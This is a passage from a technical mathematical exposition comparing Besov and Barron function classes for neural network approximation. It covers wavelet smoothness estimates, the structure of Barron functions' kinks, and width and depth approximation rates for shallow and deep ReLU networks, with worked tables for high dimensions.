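With a suitable choice of coefficients, the Besov norm is equivalent to ( Σ_k [2^(sk) A_k]^q )^(1/q) if the spline order is high enough for s. For q = ∞, a finite norm means A_k ≤ M·2^(−sk) for some constant M. The parameter s sets how fast the average coefficient size shrinks from one level to the next, and p sets which kind of average is used. With p = ∞, every coefficient at level k must be at most of order 2^(−sk). With a finite p, a single coefficient can be as large as order 2^(−k(s − d/p)) if the others at its level are zero.

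Wavelets are small localized oscillations, and their coefficients follow the same kind of rule. *Minimax Adaptive Online Nonparametric Regression over Besov Spaces* (2025) explains why for a Hölder function. A wavelet of sufficient order integrates to zero against every polynomial of low degree, so subtracting f's Taylor polynomial at the wavelet's centre doesn't change the coefficient. The wavelet has width about 2^(−k), so what remains of f near it is at most of order 2^(−ks), and so is the coefficient.

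The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, is +1 on the left half of an interval and −1 on the right half. Its coefficient is half the difference between the averages of f on the two halves. For the jump at 1/3, each level has exactly one non-zero coefficient, for the interval that contains 1/3, and that coefficient always has size 1/3. The p-averages are:

| Level k | Coefficients | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
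|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.333 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.0003 |

They shrink per level by factors of 1, 2^(−1/2) and 2^(−1), which gives the smoothness 0, 1/2 and 1 found above.

A small p thus assigns a high smoothness to functions with few large coefficients. An approximation can use its parameters for those coefficients and drop the rest. The jump has 2,047 Haar coefficients through level 10, but 11 of them, plus the overall average, reproduce it as well as all 2,047 do. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (2026) notes that when s > d/p, the best N wavelet terms approximate f with an error of order N^(−s/d) at the worst point. The exponent is the same for Hölder functions of smoothness s, which must be smooth everywhere. The gain depends on choosing the terms to suit the function.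 For p < 2, linear methods, whose predictions depend linearly on the observed outputs, have slower worst-case rates than deep networks.

### Embedding conditions

A small p also lets in functions with tall, narrow spikes, and some of these are too wild to approximate or learn. Take a single bump at level k, as tall as the Besov norm allows. Its height is of order 2^(−k(s − d/p)) and its volume is of order 2^(−kd), so its L^r norm is of order

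2^(−k(s − d/p)) · 2^(−kd/r) = 2^(−k[s − d(1/p − 1/r)]).

This shrinks at finer levels exactly when

s > d(1/p − 1/r).

Under this condition, with s > 0, every function in B^s_{p,q} has a finite L^r norm. *Constrained Kolmogorov widths* adds that the class is then compact in L^r, so for any tolerance there is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within that tolerance of one on the list. If the condition fails, spikes can be narrow enough to miss every sample without their L^r norms shrinking, so no method can learn the class unless something else, such as a bound on |f₀|, rules out such spikes.

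The mean squared error corresponds to r = 2, so the condition is s > d(1/p − 1/2), which is automatic for p ≥ 2. Setting r = ∞ gives s > d/p. The heights of the bumps then shrink fast enough for the expansion to converge uniformly, and f is continuous. With d = 100 the thresholds are:

| p | s for mean squared error | s for continuity |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | above 0 | above 0 |
| 2 | above 0 | above 50 |
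| 4/3 | above 25 | above 75 |
| 1 | above 50 | above 100 |

In one dimension, the corresponding values for p = 1 are 1/2 and 1. Classes with direction-dependent or mixed smoothness have milder thresholds.

These thresholds limit how much a small p helps in high dimension. Suppose f jumps across a flat surface, say from 0 to 1 where x₁ passes 1/3. A shift of length h changes f on a slab of thickness at most h, so f has smoothness 1/p, as in one dimension. *Regularity of Characteristic Functions in Besov-Type and Triebel–Lizorkin-Type Spaces* (2024) treats sets with much rougher boundaries, whose 0–1 functions can be less smooth but never smoother than 1/p. When d ≥ 2, the flat jump meets the condition for mean squared error only if 1/p is less than d/(2(d − 1)). This bound is 1 for d = 2, 0.56 for d = 10 and 0.505 for d = 100, while p = 2 already gives smoothness 1/2.

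A singular point affects only a few of the 2^(kd) coefficients at level k, so it adds d/p to the smoothness. A singular surface of dimension d − 1 affects about 2^(k(d−1)) of them, a fraction 2^(−k) for every d, so it adds only 1/p.

### Judging s and p for a real function

**Known physics.** You can often tell from the equations or mechanism behind the data where a function is rough. A shock wave or a boundary between two materials produces a jump, and a sudden change in force produces a kink. The exponents in the table of one-dimensional functions therefore apply across the surface where the jump or kink occurs. Solutions of diffusion equations can be smooth inside a region while their derivatives blow up near its corners. *Besov regularity of parabolic and hyperbolic PDEs* (2018) handles such solutions with weighted Sobolev spaces, which give less weight to derivatives near the boundary,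 and uses wavelet coefficients to show that these spaces lie inside Besov spaces.

DeVore (2002) recommends comparing a function's largest smoothness on the Sobolev scale with its largest smoothness on the Besov scale. An adaptive method can have an advantage for that function only if the Besov smoothness is larger. For mean squared error, the Besov scale uses the smallest p that the embedding condition allows for each s. A jump in one dimension has smoothness 1/2 on the Sobolev scale and unlimited smoothness on the Besov scale, because its smoothness 1/p always exceeds the threshold 1/p − 1/2. A Brownian path has smoothness 1/2 on both scales.

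**Wavelet coefficients.** For data on a regular grid in one, two or three dimensions, one can estimate s directly:

1. Compute the wavelet coefficients at each level k.
2. Form the p-average A_k for several values of p, such as 1, 2 and 4.
3. Plot log₂ A_k against k. The slope is −s for that p.

If s hardly changes with p, the roughness is spread over the whole domain. If s rises as p falls, the roughness is confined to a few places. The rise per unit of 1/p measures how concentrated it is, and is about d for isolated points and about 1 for surfaces.

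Two details can spoil the estimate. Most software uses wavelets with unit L² norm, whose level-k coefficients carry an extra factor of 2^(−kd/2) that must be removed before reading off the slope. This factor is why *Adaptive estimation of an additive regression function from weakly dependent data* (2011) has an extra 1/2 in the exponent of its one-dimensional weight for level k, 2^(k(s + 1/2 − 1/p)). The wavelet must also be smoother than the function. Haar coefficients of f(x) = x shrink like 2^(−k), so Haar wavelets give s = 1 even for infinitely smooth functions.

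Noise is the third problem, and it is worst for small p. Suppose we have a million equally spaced samples of the jump, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. A Haar coefficient at level 10 averages about 977 samples, so its noise is about 0.003. The noise alone gives a 1-average of about 0.0026, eight times that of the jump, so one first has to set the coefficients below the noise level to zero. *The smoothness test for a density function* (2018) develops a formal estimator of this type for probability densities on the line. It defines the smoothness for a given p through the spaces B^s_{p,∞}, and the estimate converges to the true value for piecewise smooth functions.

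**High dimension.** Level k has at least 2^(kd) coefficients, and a coefficient means little if no sample falls in its cell. A million samples therefore reach level 19 when d = 1, level 6 when d = 3 and not quite level 2 when d = 10. One or two levels are too few to establish a rate. At d = 100 even level 1 has 2^100 cells, about 10^30. In such problems s and p are assumptions that can't be checked from the data, though there may be physical reasons for them.

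Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* that smoothness classes, including Besov classes, do not separate easy functions from hard ones. One of their examples compares √x with a Brownian path, both of which have Hölder smoothness 1/2. But Besov spaces with small p do separate this pair, because the L¹ smoothness is 3/2 for √x and 1/2 for the path.

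Their other examples are sounder. The functions x² and x² + sin(500x)e^(−x)/log(2 + x) are smooth to every order, for every p, so the second function's rapid oscillation shows up only in the size of its Besov norm. They also consider the map from the edge lengths of a network of k points to the shortest distances between all pairs of points. This map is Lipschitz, and general bounds for Lipschitz functions call for a neural network whose size grows like ε^(−ck²), where ε is the error and c is a constant. By copying the steps of a standard shortest-path algorithm, they build one whose size grows only like log(1/ε).

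## Which functions satisfy one condition, the other or both

A Besov condition limits how rough a function is and how much of the domain the roughness fills. A Barron condition also depends on the shape of the rough region. Two functions on the cube [−1,1]^d, with d ≥ 2, show the difference:

- |w·x|, with ‖w‖₁ = 1, has a kink along the plane w·x = 0.
- max(‖x‖ − 1, 0), the distance from x to the unit ball, has a kink along the unit sphere.

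The planar kink and the spherical kink both have Besov smoothness 1 + 1/p in L^p, because the slope of each jumps across a smooth surface of dimension d − 1. The planar kink |w·x| is a Barron function of norm at most 2, because it equals σ(w·x) + σ(−w·x). The spherical kink is not a Barron function in any dimension d ≥ 2.

The two conditions give very different error rates for the planar kink. With d = 100 and p = 2, s = 1.5 and the Besov rate for the squared error, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), is about n^(−0.03). The minimax rate over the Barron space is n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) up to logarithmic factors, or about n^(−0.51) at d = 100. Li, Liu and Shi (2026) proved in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces* that shallow networks with a path-norm penalty attain this minimax rate. Cutting the squared error by a factor of ten takes about 94 times as many samples under the Barron guarantee and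 about 2·10^34 times as many under the Besov guarantee.

For a kink along a surface, a smaller p barely helps because the embedding condition for mean squared error keeps s below 1.52. The Besov rate is slow because it is a worst-case rate over a class that also includes functions rough throughout the 100-dimensional domain. The Barron guarantee for shallow networks doesn't apply to the spherical kink, but adding a second hidden layer avoids this problem because ‖x‖ is itself a Barron function.

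### The structure theorem

E and Wojtowytsch proved a theorem that rules out the spherical kink. In the form that Rezaei and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning*, give it, every Barron function is a finite or countable sum f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … in which

- f₀ has a continuous gradient, and
- every other term is fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(Pᵢx + bᵢ), where Pᵢ projects onto a space of some dimension kᵢ between 1 and d, and gᵢ is a Barron function whose gradient is continuous except at the origin.

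Each fᵢ is constant in d − kᵢ directions, so its kinks form a flat set of dimension d − kᵢ. That set is a plane of dimension d − 1 when kᵢ = 1 and a single point when kᵢ = d. The kinks of a Barron function therefore lie in a countable union of flat sets.

The reason is that the total weight is finite. As in the proof of the inverse theorem, rescale every neuron so that f becomes the integral of σ(w·x + b) against a distribution μ of positive and negative weight over the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions. A neuron has a kink at x only if w·x + b = 0. E and Wojtowytsch show that the slope of f in a direction v jumps at x by the integral of |w·v| against μ over exactly those neurons. If they carry no weight, f has no kink at x. The proof then takes the weight apart:

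1. Pull out every single neuron with non-zero weight. Only finitely many can have weight above any given size, so there are countably many. Each has a kink along a whole plane.
2. Pull out every great circle of neurons that still carries weight. Two great circles share only two points, which now weigh nothing, so the weights of different circles add up, and again there can be only countably many.
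3. Do the same for great spheres of dimension 2, 3 and so on, up to d − 1.

The neurons with a kink at x form a great sphere of dimension d − 1. The part that remains at the end gives no weight to any such sphere, so it has a continuous gradient and is f₀. For each piece from steps 1 to 3, the neurons with a kink at a point y are either the whole piece or a smaller great sphere, which has zero weight. The points y where they are the whole piece solve the linear equations w·y + b = 0 for all neurons in the piece, so these points form a flat set.

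The function max(‖x‖ − 1, 0) isn't a Barron function, because it has a kink at every point of the unit sphere, and countably many flat sets can cover only a part of the sphere with zero surface area. Intuitively, a network can make the kink at one point of the sphere with a neuron whose plane touches the sphere there, but it would need infinitely many such neurons with the same weight, each at a different point.

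### Kinks that stop, and kinks everywhere

Rezaei and Wojtowytsch proved that, in two dimensions, if a Barron function has square-integrable second derivatives away from a closed set of finite length, its kinks fill whole lines across the domain. The product σ(x₁)σ(x₂) has kinks along two half-lines that meet at the origin, so it isn't a Barron function, even though both factors are. E and Wojtowytsch rule out max(x₁, …, x_d) for d ≥ 3 for a similar reason, because the plane x₁ = x₂ has a kink only where the other coordinates are smaller. With two coordinates the kink fills the whole line, and max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + σ(x₂ − x₁) is a Barron function.

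A Barron function can have infinitely many flat kinks. In one dimension, a function is Barron exactly when its slope has bounded variation. Some bounded, increasing functions jump at every rational number, and the antiderivative of any such function is a Barron function with a kink at each rational.

How much the restriction to Barron functions matters depends on how one measures the error. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch show that Barron functions can approximate any Lipschitz function in value and, on average over the domain, in gradient. For a large class of physical energies that involve only a function and its gradient, the lowest energy over Barron functions therefore equals the lowest over Lipschitz functions. They also construct an exception, in which a thin elastic sheet held at its boundary can lower its energy by folding along a circle. Shallow networks can fold the sheet only along straight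 lines, and their lowest energy stays strictly higher at any width.

### How much ordinary smoothness is enough

Besov conditions do imply Barron conditions if s is large enough. Liao and Ming (2025), in *Spectral Barron Space for Deep Neural Network Approximation*, proved for functions on the whole of R^d that

B^(s+d/2)_{2,1} ⊂ spectral Barron space of order s ⊂ B^s_{∞,1}.

In these inclusions, the space on the left is the largest Besov space with p, q ≥ 1 contained in the spectral Barron space, and the space on the right is the smallest that contains it.

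The d/2 comes from the volume of frequency shells. Shell j contains the frequencies with ‖ω‖ between 2^(j−1) and 2^(j+1), so its volume is of order 2^(jd). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of |f̂| over the shell is at most the square root of this volume, of order 2^(jd/2), times the L² norm of f̂ on the shell. The weight ‖ω‖^s adds a factor of order 2^(js), and summing over shells gives the Besov norm with smoothness s + d/2, p = 2 and q = 1. The inclusion on the right holds because the part of f from one shell is nowhere larger than the integral of |f̂| over that shell.

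Liao and Ming point out that the smoothness required in these inclusions grows with d but the constants do not, and the constant in the left-hand inclusion tends to zero. *Functional Analysis and Partial Differential Equations in Spectral Barron Spaces* (Choulli, Lu and Takase, 2025) gives a simpler Sobolev version with the same d/2, in which more than s + d/2 derivatives in L² are enough for order s. The paper also shows that the product of two functions in the spectral space stays in it. This fails for the Barron space, which contains σ(x₁) and σ(x₂) but not their product.

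Functions with (d+3)/2 derivatives in L² lie in the Barron space itself. He and Tian (2026), in *Sharp Sobolev Sandwich and Approximation Rates of Radon-Domain L^p Ridge Integral Spaces*, give a short Fourier proof that these functions are exactly those in one kernel space, which lies inside the Barron space. A counting argument shows that fewer derivatives are not enough. Shallow networks approximate Barron functions with an L² error of order W^(−(d+3)/(2d)), while no method with about W parameters of moderate size can achieve a smaller error than W^(−s/d) on a Sobolev class of order s, up to logarithms. If a Sobolev class with s below (d+3)/2 lay inside the Barron space, shallow networks would violate that limit.

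At d = 100, ordinary smoothness therefore guarantees the Barron condition only for functions with at least 51.5 derivatives in L². Barron functions themselves must be Lipschitz but need not be differentiable everywhere; |w·x| is an example. Lu and Zhang show that with smoother activation functions, every function in the space has bounded derivatives up to a chosen order if the norm penalizes large incoming weights heavily enough.

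In the other direction, every Barron function f satisfies a modest Besov condition. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch proved that the gradient of f has bounded variation, essentially because each neuron's slope jumps on a single plane. Shifting x by a distance h therefore changes the gradient by an amount of order h in L¹. The change is also bounded at every point because f is Lipschitz, so it is of order h^(1/p) in L^p for every p ≥ 1. Hence f has Besov smoothness at least 1 + 1/p, which is the smoothness of a function with a single kink along a plane.

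This also separates the two Barron conditions. The function

Σ_j 2^(−1.5j) cos(2^j x₁), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …,

has smoothness 1.5 in every L^p, so in L² it is exactly as smooth as the planar and spherical kinks. Its Fourier moment C_f is finite, because its waves have maximum slopes 2^(−j/2), which add up to about 3.4. But its slope is a Weierstrass function, which is differentiable nowhere and so cannot have bounded variation. It meets Barron's original condition and isn't in the Barron space for ReLU. The planar kink is the opposite case.

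### Critical Besov classes

Because a small p tolerates isolated singularities, a condition with p < 1 can admit functions that fail every L² condition of this kind. Li and Wang (2026), in *Sharp embeddings between quasi-Banach Besov spaces and shallow ReLU variation spaces*, settled this case for ReLU^k, the activation σ(t)^k. For p < 1, the space B^s_{p,q} lies in the variation space of ReLU^k if

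s > k + d/p, or s = k + d/p and q ≤ 1.

The threshold cannot be lowered. The argument is to sum the weight that a network needs at each scale. Let j index the levels of the expansion of f in bumps of width 2^(−j), since k now denotes the power of ReLU.

1. A bump of height 1 and width 2^(−j) needs a total weight of order 2^(jk). For ReLU that is 2^j, about the slope of the bump.
2. If f has Besov norm 1, the coefficients α at level j satisfy (Σ|α|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 2^(−j(s − d/p)), up to a constant.
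3. For p ≤ 1 the plain sum Σ|α| is never larger than (Σ|α|^p)^(1/p). Level j therefore costs at most 2^(jk) · 2^(−j(s − d/p)) = 2^(−j(s − k − d/p)).

Above the threshold, the weight needed at each level shrinks geometrically from one level to the next, so the total is finite. At the threshold, every level may need about the same weight, and the total is finite only because q ≤ 1 bounds it directly. Below the threshold, a single bump as tall as the Besov norm allows needs more and more weight as it narrows, so no multiple of the Barron norm's unit ball contains the whole Besov class.

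Wang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU Neural Networks on Critical Besov Classes*, points out that this failure concerns the class as a whole. Individual functions below the threshold may still have a small variation norm. For example, the planar kink has smoothness 1 + 1/p, which is far below 1 + d/p in high dimension, but its variation norm is at most 2. The spherical kink has the same smoothness, so no embedding of Besov spaces can distinguish the two.

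For isolated singular points, the threshold is nearly sharp. A function that behaves like ‖x − x₀‖^a near one point has smoothness a + d/p, so for ReLU it meets the condition when a > 1. When a < 1 it isn't Lipschitz, so it can't be a Barron function. The cone ‖x‖, with a = 1, is on the threshold with q = ∞, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it is a Barron function. Li and Wang apply the result to the equation −Δu = 1 on the unit square, with u = 0 on the boundary. The solution behaves like r² log r near each corner, where r is the distance to the corner. It has smoothness of every order below 2 + 2/p, and the threshold is 1 + 2/p, so it is a Barron function.

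Li and Wang expect their techniques to extend to p > 1. The formula 1 + d/p cannot hold all the way to p = 2, because there it would give 1 + d/2, half a derivative less than the (d+3)/2 that the counting argument requires. Their constants may also depend on d, so in high dimension the theorem guarantees a norm that is finite but not necessarily small.

### Between kernel spaces and the Barron space

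Recent work fills the gap between kernel spaces, which fix the distribution of incoming weights and biases, and the Barron space, which lets it depend on f. Fix the uniform distribution over unit directions and biases, and take the functions

f(x) = average of a(w, b) σ(w·x + b),

where |a|^p has a finite average. The exponent p = 2 gives the kernel space of He and Tian, and p = 1 gives a space close to the Barron space. The spaces grow as p falls. Here, unlike in the Barron norm, the exponent matters, because the distribution of neurons cannot change with f.

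He and Tian worked out how these spaces compare with ordinary smoothness. For ReLU and 1 < p < ∞, every function with

(d+3)/2 + (d−1)·|1/p − 1/2|

derivatives in L^p belongs to the space, and every member has at least (d+3)/2 − (d−1)·|1/p − 1/2| derivatives in L^p. Neither number can be improved. Two of the derivatives come from the ReLU kink, and averaging over all directions adds (d−1)/2 more in L², but fewer in other L^p norms.

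He and Tian also bound the error of networks that fix all incoming weights before seeing f, most simply by drawing them at random, and adjust only the outgoing weights. At d = 100 the results are:

| p | Derivatives every member has | Derivatives that suffice | L^p error with width W and fixed incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5 | 51.5 | W^(−0.52) |
| 1.5 | 35 | 68 | W^(−0.35) |
| 1.25 | 21.8 | 81.2 | W^(−0.22) |
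| near 1 | about 2 | about 101 | W^(−0.02) |

Every function in these spaces has more than two derivatives in L^p for every p > 1. A single neuron whose planar kink crosses the domain has fewer than two, so it belongs to none of them. As p approaches 1, the guarantee for fixed incoming weights almost vanishes.

The intermediate spaces have so far added little for networks that also adapt their incoming weights. Li and colleagues derived approximation rates for p between 1 and 2, such as W^(−0.35) in L² at p = 1.5 and d = 100. But all these spaces lie inside the Barron space, where the known rate is already faster, at W^(−0.515).

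### Examples side by side

The table gives the largest smoothness s for which each function lies in B^s_{p,∞}, or the supremum of such s if there is no largest value. The domain is [−1,1]^d with d ≥ 3, except for the Poisson equation.

| Function | Besov smoothness in L^p | Finite C_f | Barron space | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−‖x‖²/2) | every order | yes | yes | the Fourier transform decays very fast |
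| solution of −Δu = 1 on the unit square | 2 + 2/p | yes | yes | it is singular only at the corners, and mildly |
| \|w·x\| | 1 + 1/p | no | yes | it is the sum of two neurons |
| ‖x‖ | 1 + d/p | no | yes | it is an average of neurons over all directions |
| function of x₁ with a kink at every rational | 1 + 1/p for p ≥ 1 | no | yes | its slope has bounded variation |
| Σ_j 2^(−1.5j) cos(2^j x₁) | 3/2 | yes | no | its slope has unbounded variation |
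| max(‖x‖ − 1, 0) | 1 + 1/p | no | no | the kink follows a sphere |
| max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 1 + 1/p | no | no | the kinks stop partway across the domain |
| σ(x₁)σ(x₂) | 1 + 1/p | no | no | the kinks stop partway across the domain |
| √\|x₁\| | 1/2 + 1/p | no | no | its slope is unbounded |
| 1 if x₁ > 1/3, otherwise 0 | 1/p | no | no | it is discontinuous |

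## Width and depth needed under the Barron condition

A short argument using randomly drawn neurons gives a width sufficient to approximate a function with a finite Barron norm to a given accuracy. Barron credits the argument to Bernard Maurey, and many later results refine it. Below, the L² error is the square root of the mean squared error, so an L² error of order W^(−1/2) means a squared error of order 1/W.

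### Drawing neurons at random

Suppose f has Barron norm ‖f‖_B on the cube. Then f(x) is the average of a·σ(b·x + c) over some distribution ρ of neurons. For ReLU, rescaling lets us choose ρ so that every neuron has the same size |a|(‖b‖₁ + |c|) = M, with M as close to ‖f‖_B as we like. The proof then takes five steps:

1. Draw W neurons independently from ρ and let f_W be the average of their outputs. This is a shallow network of width W.
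2. Fix an input x. Each neuron's output at x is a random number with mean f(x) and size at most M, so its variance is at most M² − f(x)².
3. Averaging W independent draws divides the variance by W. The expected value of (f_W(x) − f(x))² is therefore at most M²/W.
4. The same bound holds at every x, so the expected mean squared error is at most M²/W for any distribution of the inputs.
5. At least one draw does no worse than the expected value. A network of width W with mean squared error at most M²/W therefore exists.

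Approximating f to squared error ε takes about ‖f‖_B²/ε neurons. The dimension d does not appear in the exponent, for the same reason that an opinion poll's accuracy depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the country's population. The required width can still depend on d through ‖f‖_B.

Every network drawn this way also has path norm M, so the approximation doesn't rely on huge weights that cancel. In their proof, E and colleagues control only the average squared size of the neurons and get slightly weaker constants, with a squared error of at most 3‖f‖_B²/W and a path norm of at most 2‖f‖_B.

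One can also choose the neurons one at a time. Barron refines a lemma by Lee Jones in which each step scales down the current network's output and adds the neuron that reduces the error most. If e is the squared error before a step, the squared error afterwards is at most eM²/(e + M²). So 1/e grows by at least 1/M² per step, and after W steps e is at most M²/W. Each step still requires searching an error surface with many local minima.

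### Barron's bound for a Gaussian

Barron's own theorem is about neurons with a sigmoidal activation, which rises from 0 to 1. He writes f(x) − f(0) as an average of cosine waves, choosing the wave with frequency ω with probability proportional to ‖ω‖|f̂(ω)|. Each wave then has a slope of at most C_f, the Fourier moment. On a ball of radius r, such a wave rises and falls by at most 2rC_f in total, so a staircase of steps with total weight 2rC_f can follow it. A steep enough sigmoid is close to a step. The sampling argument then gives, for any distribution of inputs on the ball,

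mean squared error ≤ (2rC_f)²/W.

For f(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2) on the unit ball with d = 100, C_f is just under √d = 10, so the bound is about 400/W, and about 40,000 neurons guarantee a squared error of 0.01. In a note added in proof, Barron subtracts 1/2 from the sigmoid, so that its values lie between −1/2 and 1/2. This halves the maximum magnitude of each neuron's output and divides the bound by four, so 10,000 neurons are enough. Each has d + 2 = 102 parameters, so the network has about a million.

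On the unit ball, f ranges only from 0.61 to 1, so the constant 0.80 approximates it with a squared error of at most 0.039, using no neurons. A constant does even better if the inputs are uniform on the ball. In 100 dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, where f is close to 0.61, and the best constant has a squared error of about 0.000035. Barron's improved bound guarantees a smaller error only with almost three million neurons.

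Barron also discusses giving the network the squares of the inputs as extra inputs. A step neuron can then test whether ‖x‖² exceeds a threshold. A constant plus one such neuron is enough to approximate this Gaussian with an error of at most 0.0984 everywhere, and so a squared error under 0.01. The network outputs one value where f is above 0.80 and another where it is below.

The bound is loose because it covers the worst function with the same C_f and the worst distribution of inputs. It can still be useful in very high dimension when C_f is small. Barron applies it to functions of a whole signal x(t) on [0,1], which has infinitely many coordinates. His example is

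f(x) = exp(−½ ∫∫ x(s) x(t) R(s,t) ds dt),

where R is the covariance of a random signal whose variance is 1 at every time. For this f, C_f is at most 1. For signals of length at most 1 the original bound is therefore 4/W, and 400 neurons guarantee a squared error of 0.01.

### What a fixed set of functions cannot do

Polynomial, spline and Fourier expansions, and networks with frozen incoming weights, all fix W functions in advance and adjust only their coefficients. Barron proved that for any such choice of W functions, some function with Fourier moment at most C has a squared error of at least a constant times (C/d)²·W^(−2/d) on the d-dimensional unit cube.

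The proof uses 2W waves of the form cos(2πk·x), where k is a vector of non-negative whole numbers. The waves are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero. The combinations of W fixed functions form a space of dimension at most W, which can capture, on average, at most half of the waves' squared size. For at least one wave, the squared error is therefore at least half of its squared size. If k₁ + … + k_d is at most m for every wave, the class contains each wave scaled to a height of C/(2πm), so the squared error is at least (C/(4πm))² for at least one of them.

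The number of waves with small m is (m + d)!/(m!·d!), which is very large in high dimension. For d = 100, Barron's argument gives the following numbers in units of C², where C is the Fourier moment with frequencies measured by ‖ω‖₁. The last column is his upper bound C²/W for neurons chosen based on f.

| m | Number of functions W | Fixed functions: at least | Adapted neurons: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
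| 2 | 2,575 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 88,425 | 0.0007 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 2,299,063 | 0.0004 | 0.0000004 |

From the first row to the last, W grows by a factor of about 900. The lower bound on the error with fixed functions falls by a factor of 4, while the upper bound with neurons falls by a factor of about 900. For large W at d = 100, cutting W^(−2/d) by a factor of ten takes 10^50 times as many fixed functions. The exponents are equal at d = 2, so the bounds show an advantage for neurons only from d = 3 upward.

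The lower bound concerns the class as a whole. No basis suits every function in it, though a particular basis may suit a particular function very well, as polynomials in ‖x‖² suit the Gaussian.

### The sharp rate for shallow networks

The sampling argument ignores the fact that two neurons with nearly the same weights compute nearly the same function. Siegel and Xu (2022), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*, exploit this for ReLU^k, where k = 0 stands for a step. For every function in the variation space, they obtain an L² error of order

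W^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)).

The proof improves the sampling argument as follows:

1. After normalization, a neuron is a point on a d-dimensional surface, given by a unit direction and a bias. Cut the surface into W cells with diameter of order W^(−1/d).
2. Pick a fixed number of reference neurons in each cell (d + 1 for ReLU). Approximate every other neuron in the cell by polynomial interpolation between them.
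3. The error of this interpolation is of order W^(−(2k+1)/(2d)). The reason is that the k-th derivative of a neuron with respect to its weights is a step. Moving the plane of a step by a distance δ changes it on a strip of thickness about δ, which has L² size √δ. A neuron therefore has smoothness k + 1/2 as a function of its weights.
4. Write f as an average of interpolated neurons plus an average of remainders. The first average is a combination of the reference neurons, so the network can represent it exactly with (d + 1)W neurons in the case of ReLU.
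5. Approximate the second average by drawing W remainders at random. They are smaller than the original neurons by the factor in step 3, so the sampling error W^(−1/2) shrinks by that factor too.

Siegel and Xu warn that the constants may be large. They also prove that the exponent is the best possible as long as the outgoing weights stay bounded. To do so, they construct so many nearly orthogonal functions in the class that networks of width W cannot approximate them all at a faster rate.

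| Activation | L² error at d = 2 | L² error at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| step (k = 0) | W^(−0.75) | W^(−0.505) |
| ReLU (k = 1) | W^(−1.25) | W^(−0.515) |
| ReLU² (k = 2) | W^(−1.75) | W^(−0.525) |

For ReLU networks, cutting the squared error by a factor of ten requires 2.5 times the width at d = 2 and 9.4 times the width at d = 100, compared with ten times under plain sampling. The simple rule W ≈ ‖f‖_B²/ε therefore has nearly the right exponent in high dimension, and a better estimate of the width has to come from a better estimate of the norm or the constant.

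Siegel and Xu also show that the best possible L² error on the same class using W fixed functions is of order W^(−(2k+1)/(2d)), which is the earlier rate without the 1/2 in the exponent. For ReLU at d = 100, this is W^(−0.015), so reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 10^33 times as many functions.

### Finite width on critical Besov classes

The Besov classes on the embedding threshold s = k + d/p, with p < 1 and q ≤ 1, lie inside the variation space, so the rates above apply to them. Because their roughness is isolated, one may hope that they are easier to approximate than the general Barron function. Wang worked out how much easier. For d ≥ 3 and outgoing weights with a bounded total, the L² error is of order W^(−γ), up to logarithms for larger p, where γ is the smaller of

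(k + d/2)/(d − 1) and (k + d/2 + 1/p − 1/2)/d.

As p falls, the second number grows, but once it passes the first, lowering p further gives no gain. This limit arises because a network of width W has at most W neuron directions, spread over a sphere of dimension d − 1, while some radial functions, constructed by Wang, need many directions at once.

For ReLU at d = 3, γ is close to the general Barron rate of 1 when p is close to 1, and it rises to 1.25 at p = 4/7. At d = 100, γ rises only from 0.5150 to 0.5152. Isolated roughness therefore gives a shallow network a real advantage in three dimensions but practically none in a hundred.

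Wang compares these rates with finite elements, the standard method for physical equations, which divides the domain into cells and uses a polynomial on each. In three dimensions, linear finite elements with N cells have an L² error of order N^(−2/3), compared with W^(−1) or better for the network. The comparison covers only the best possible approximation, not the computation needed to find the network, and it leaves out finite elements with stretched cells or varying polynomial degree.

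### What more layers buy for rough functions

Depth helps most with functions that are too rough for the classical Barron condition. The relevant classes are the spectral Barron spaces of small order s. Liao and Ming proved that a ReLU network with L hidden layers of W neurons approximates every such function with an L² error of order

W^(−sL), provided that 0 < sL ≤ 1/2.

A matching lower bound also holds for the class. The constant in front is the integral of ‖ω‖^s |f̂(ω)| times a number that doesn't depend on d.

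For a shallow network, order s = 1/2 is enough for the rate W^(−1/2), whereas Barron assumed order 1. With L layers, the required order drops to s = 1/(2L), which is 1/4 for two layers and 1/10 for five. For s = 1/10, the L² error of a shallow network scales as W^(−0.1), so cutting the squared error by a factor of ten takes 100,000 times as many neurons, compared with ten times as many per layer in a five-layer network.

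A rough calculation explains the exponent. At any point, waves with frequency above R contribute at most R^(−s) times the integral in the Barron condition, so omitting them causes an error of that order. A shallow ReLU network needs a neuron for every turn of a wave, so W neurons can only reach frequencies of order W. In a deep network, each layer can multiply the number of turns by about W, so L layers can reach frequencies of order W^L, and the error is of order W^(−sL). Sampling which waves to include adds an error of order W^(−1/2), so the exponent stops improving once sL reaches 1/2. A full proof also requires building many waves from a limited number of neurons, which is possible because high-frequency waves are sampled rarely.

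The comparison changes if one counts parameters, because the number of parameters P grows like the width W for one hidden layer and like W² for more. The L² error is therefore of order P^(−s) for one hidden layer and P^(−sL/2) for L ≥ 2 hidden layers. Adding a second hidden layer doesn't improve the exponent, but adding a third does.

These errors are averages over the domain, and a network can have a small average error while being badly wrong in a few places. Liao, Ming and Yu (2025), in *Sharp Uniform Approximation for Spectral Barron Functions by Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to other ways of measuring the error:

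- In L^p with finite p, the error is still of order W^(−sL), with an extra factor of √p.
- At the worst point of the cube, it is of order W^(−sL)·√(ln W), with an extra factor of √(dL).

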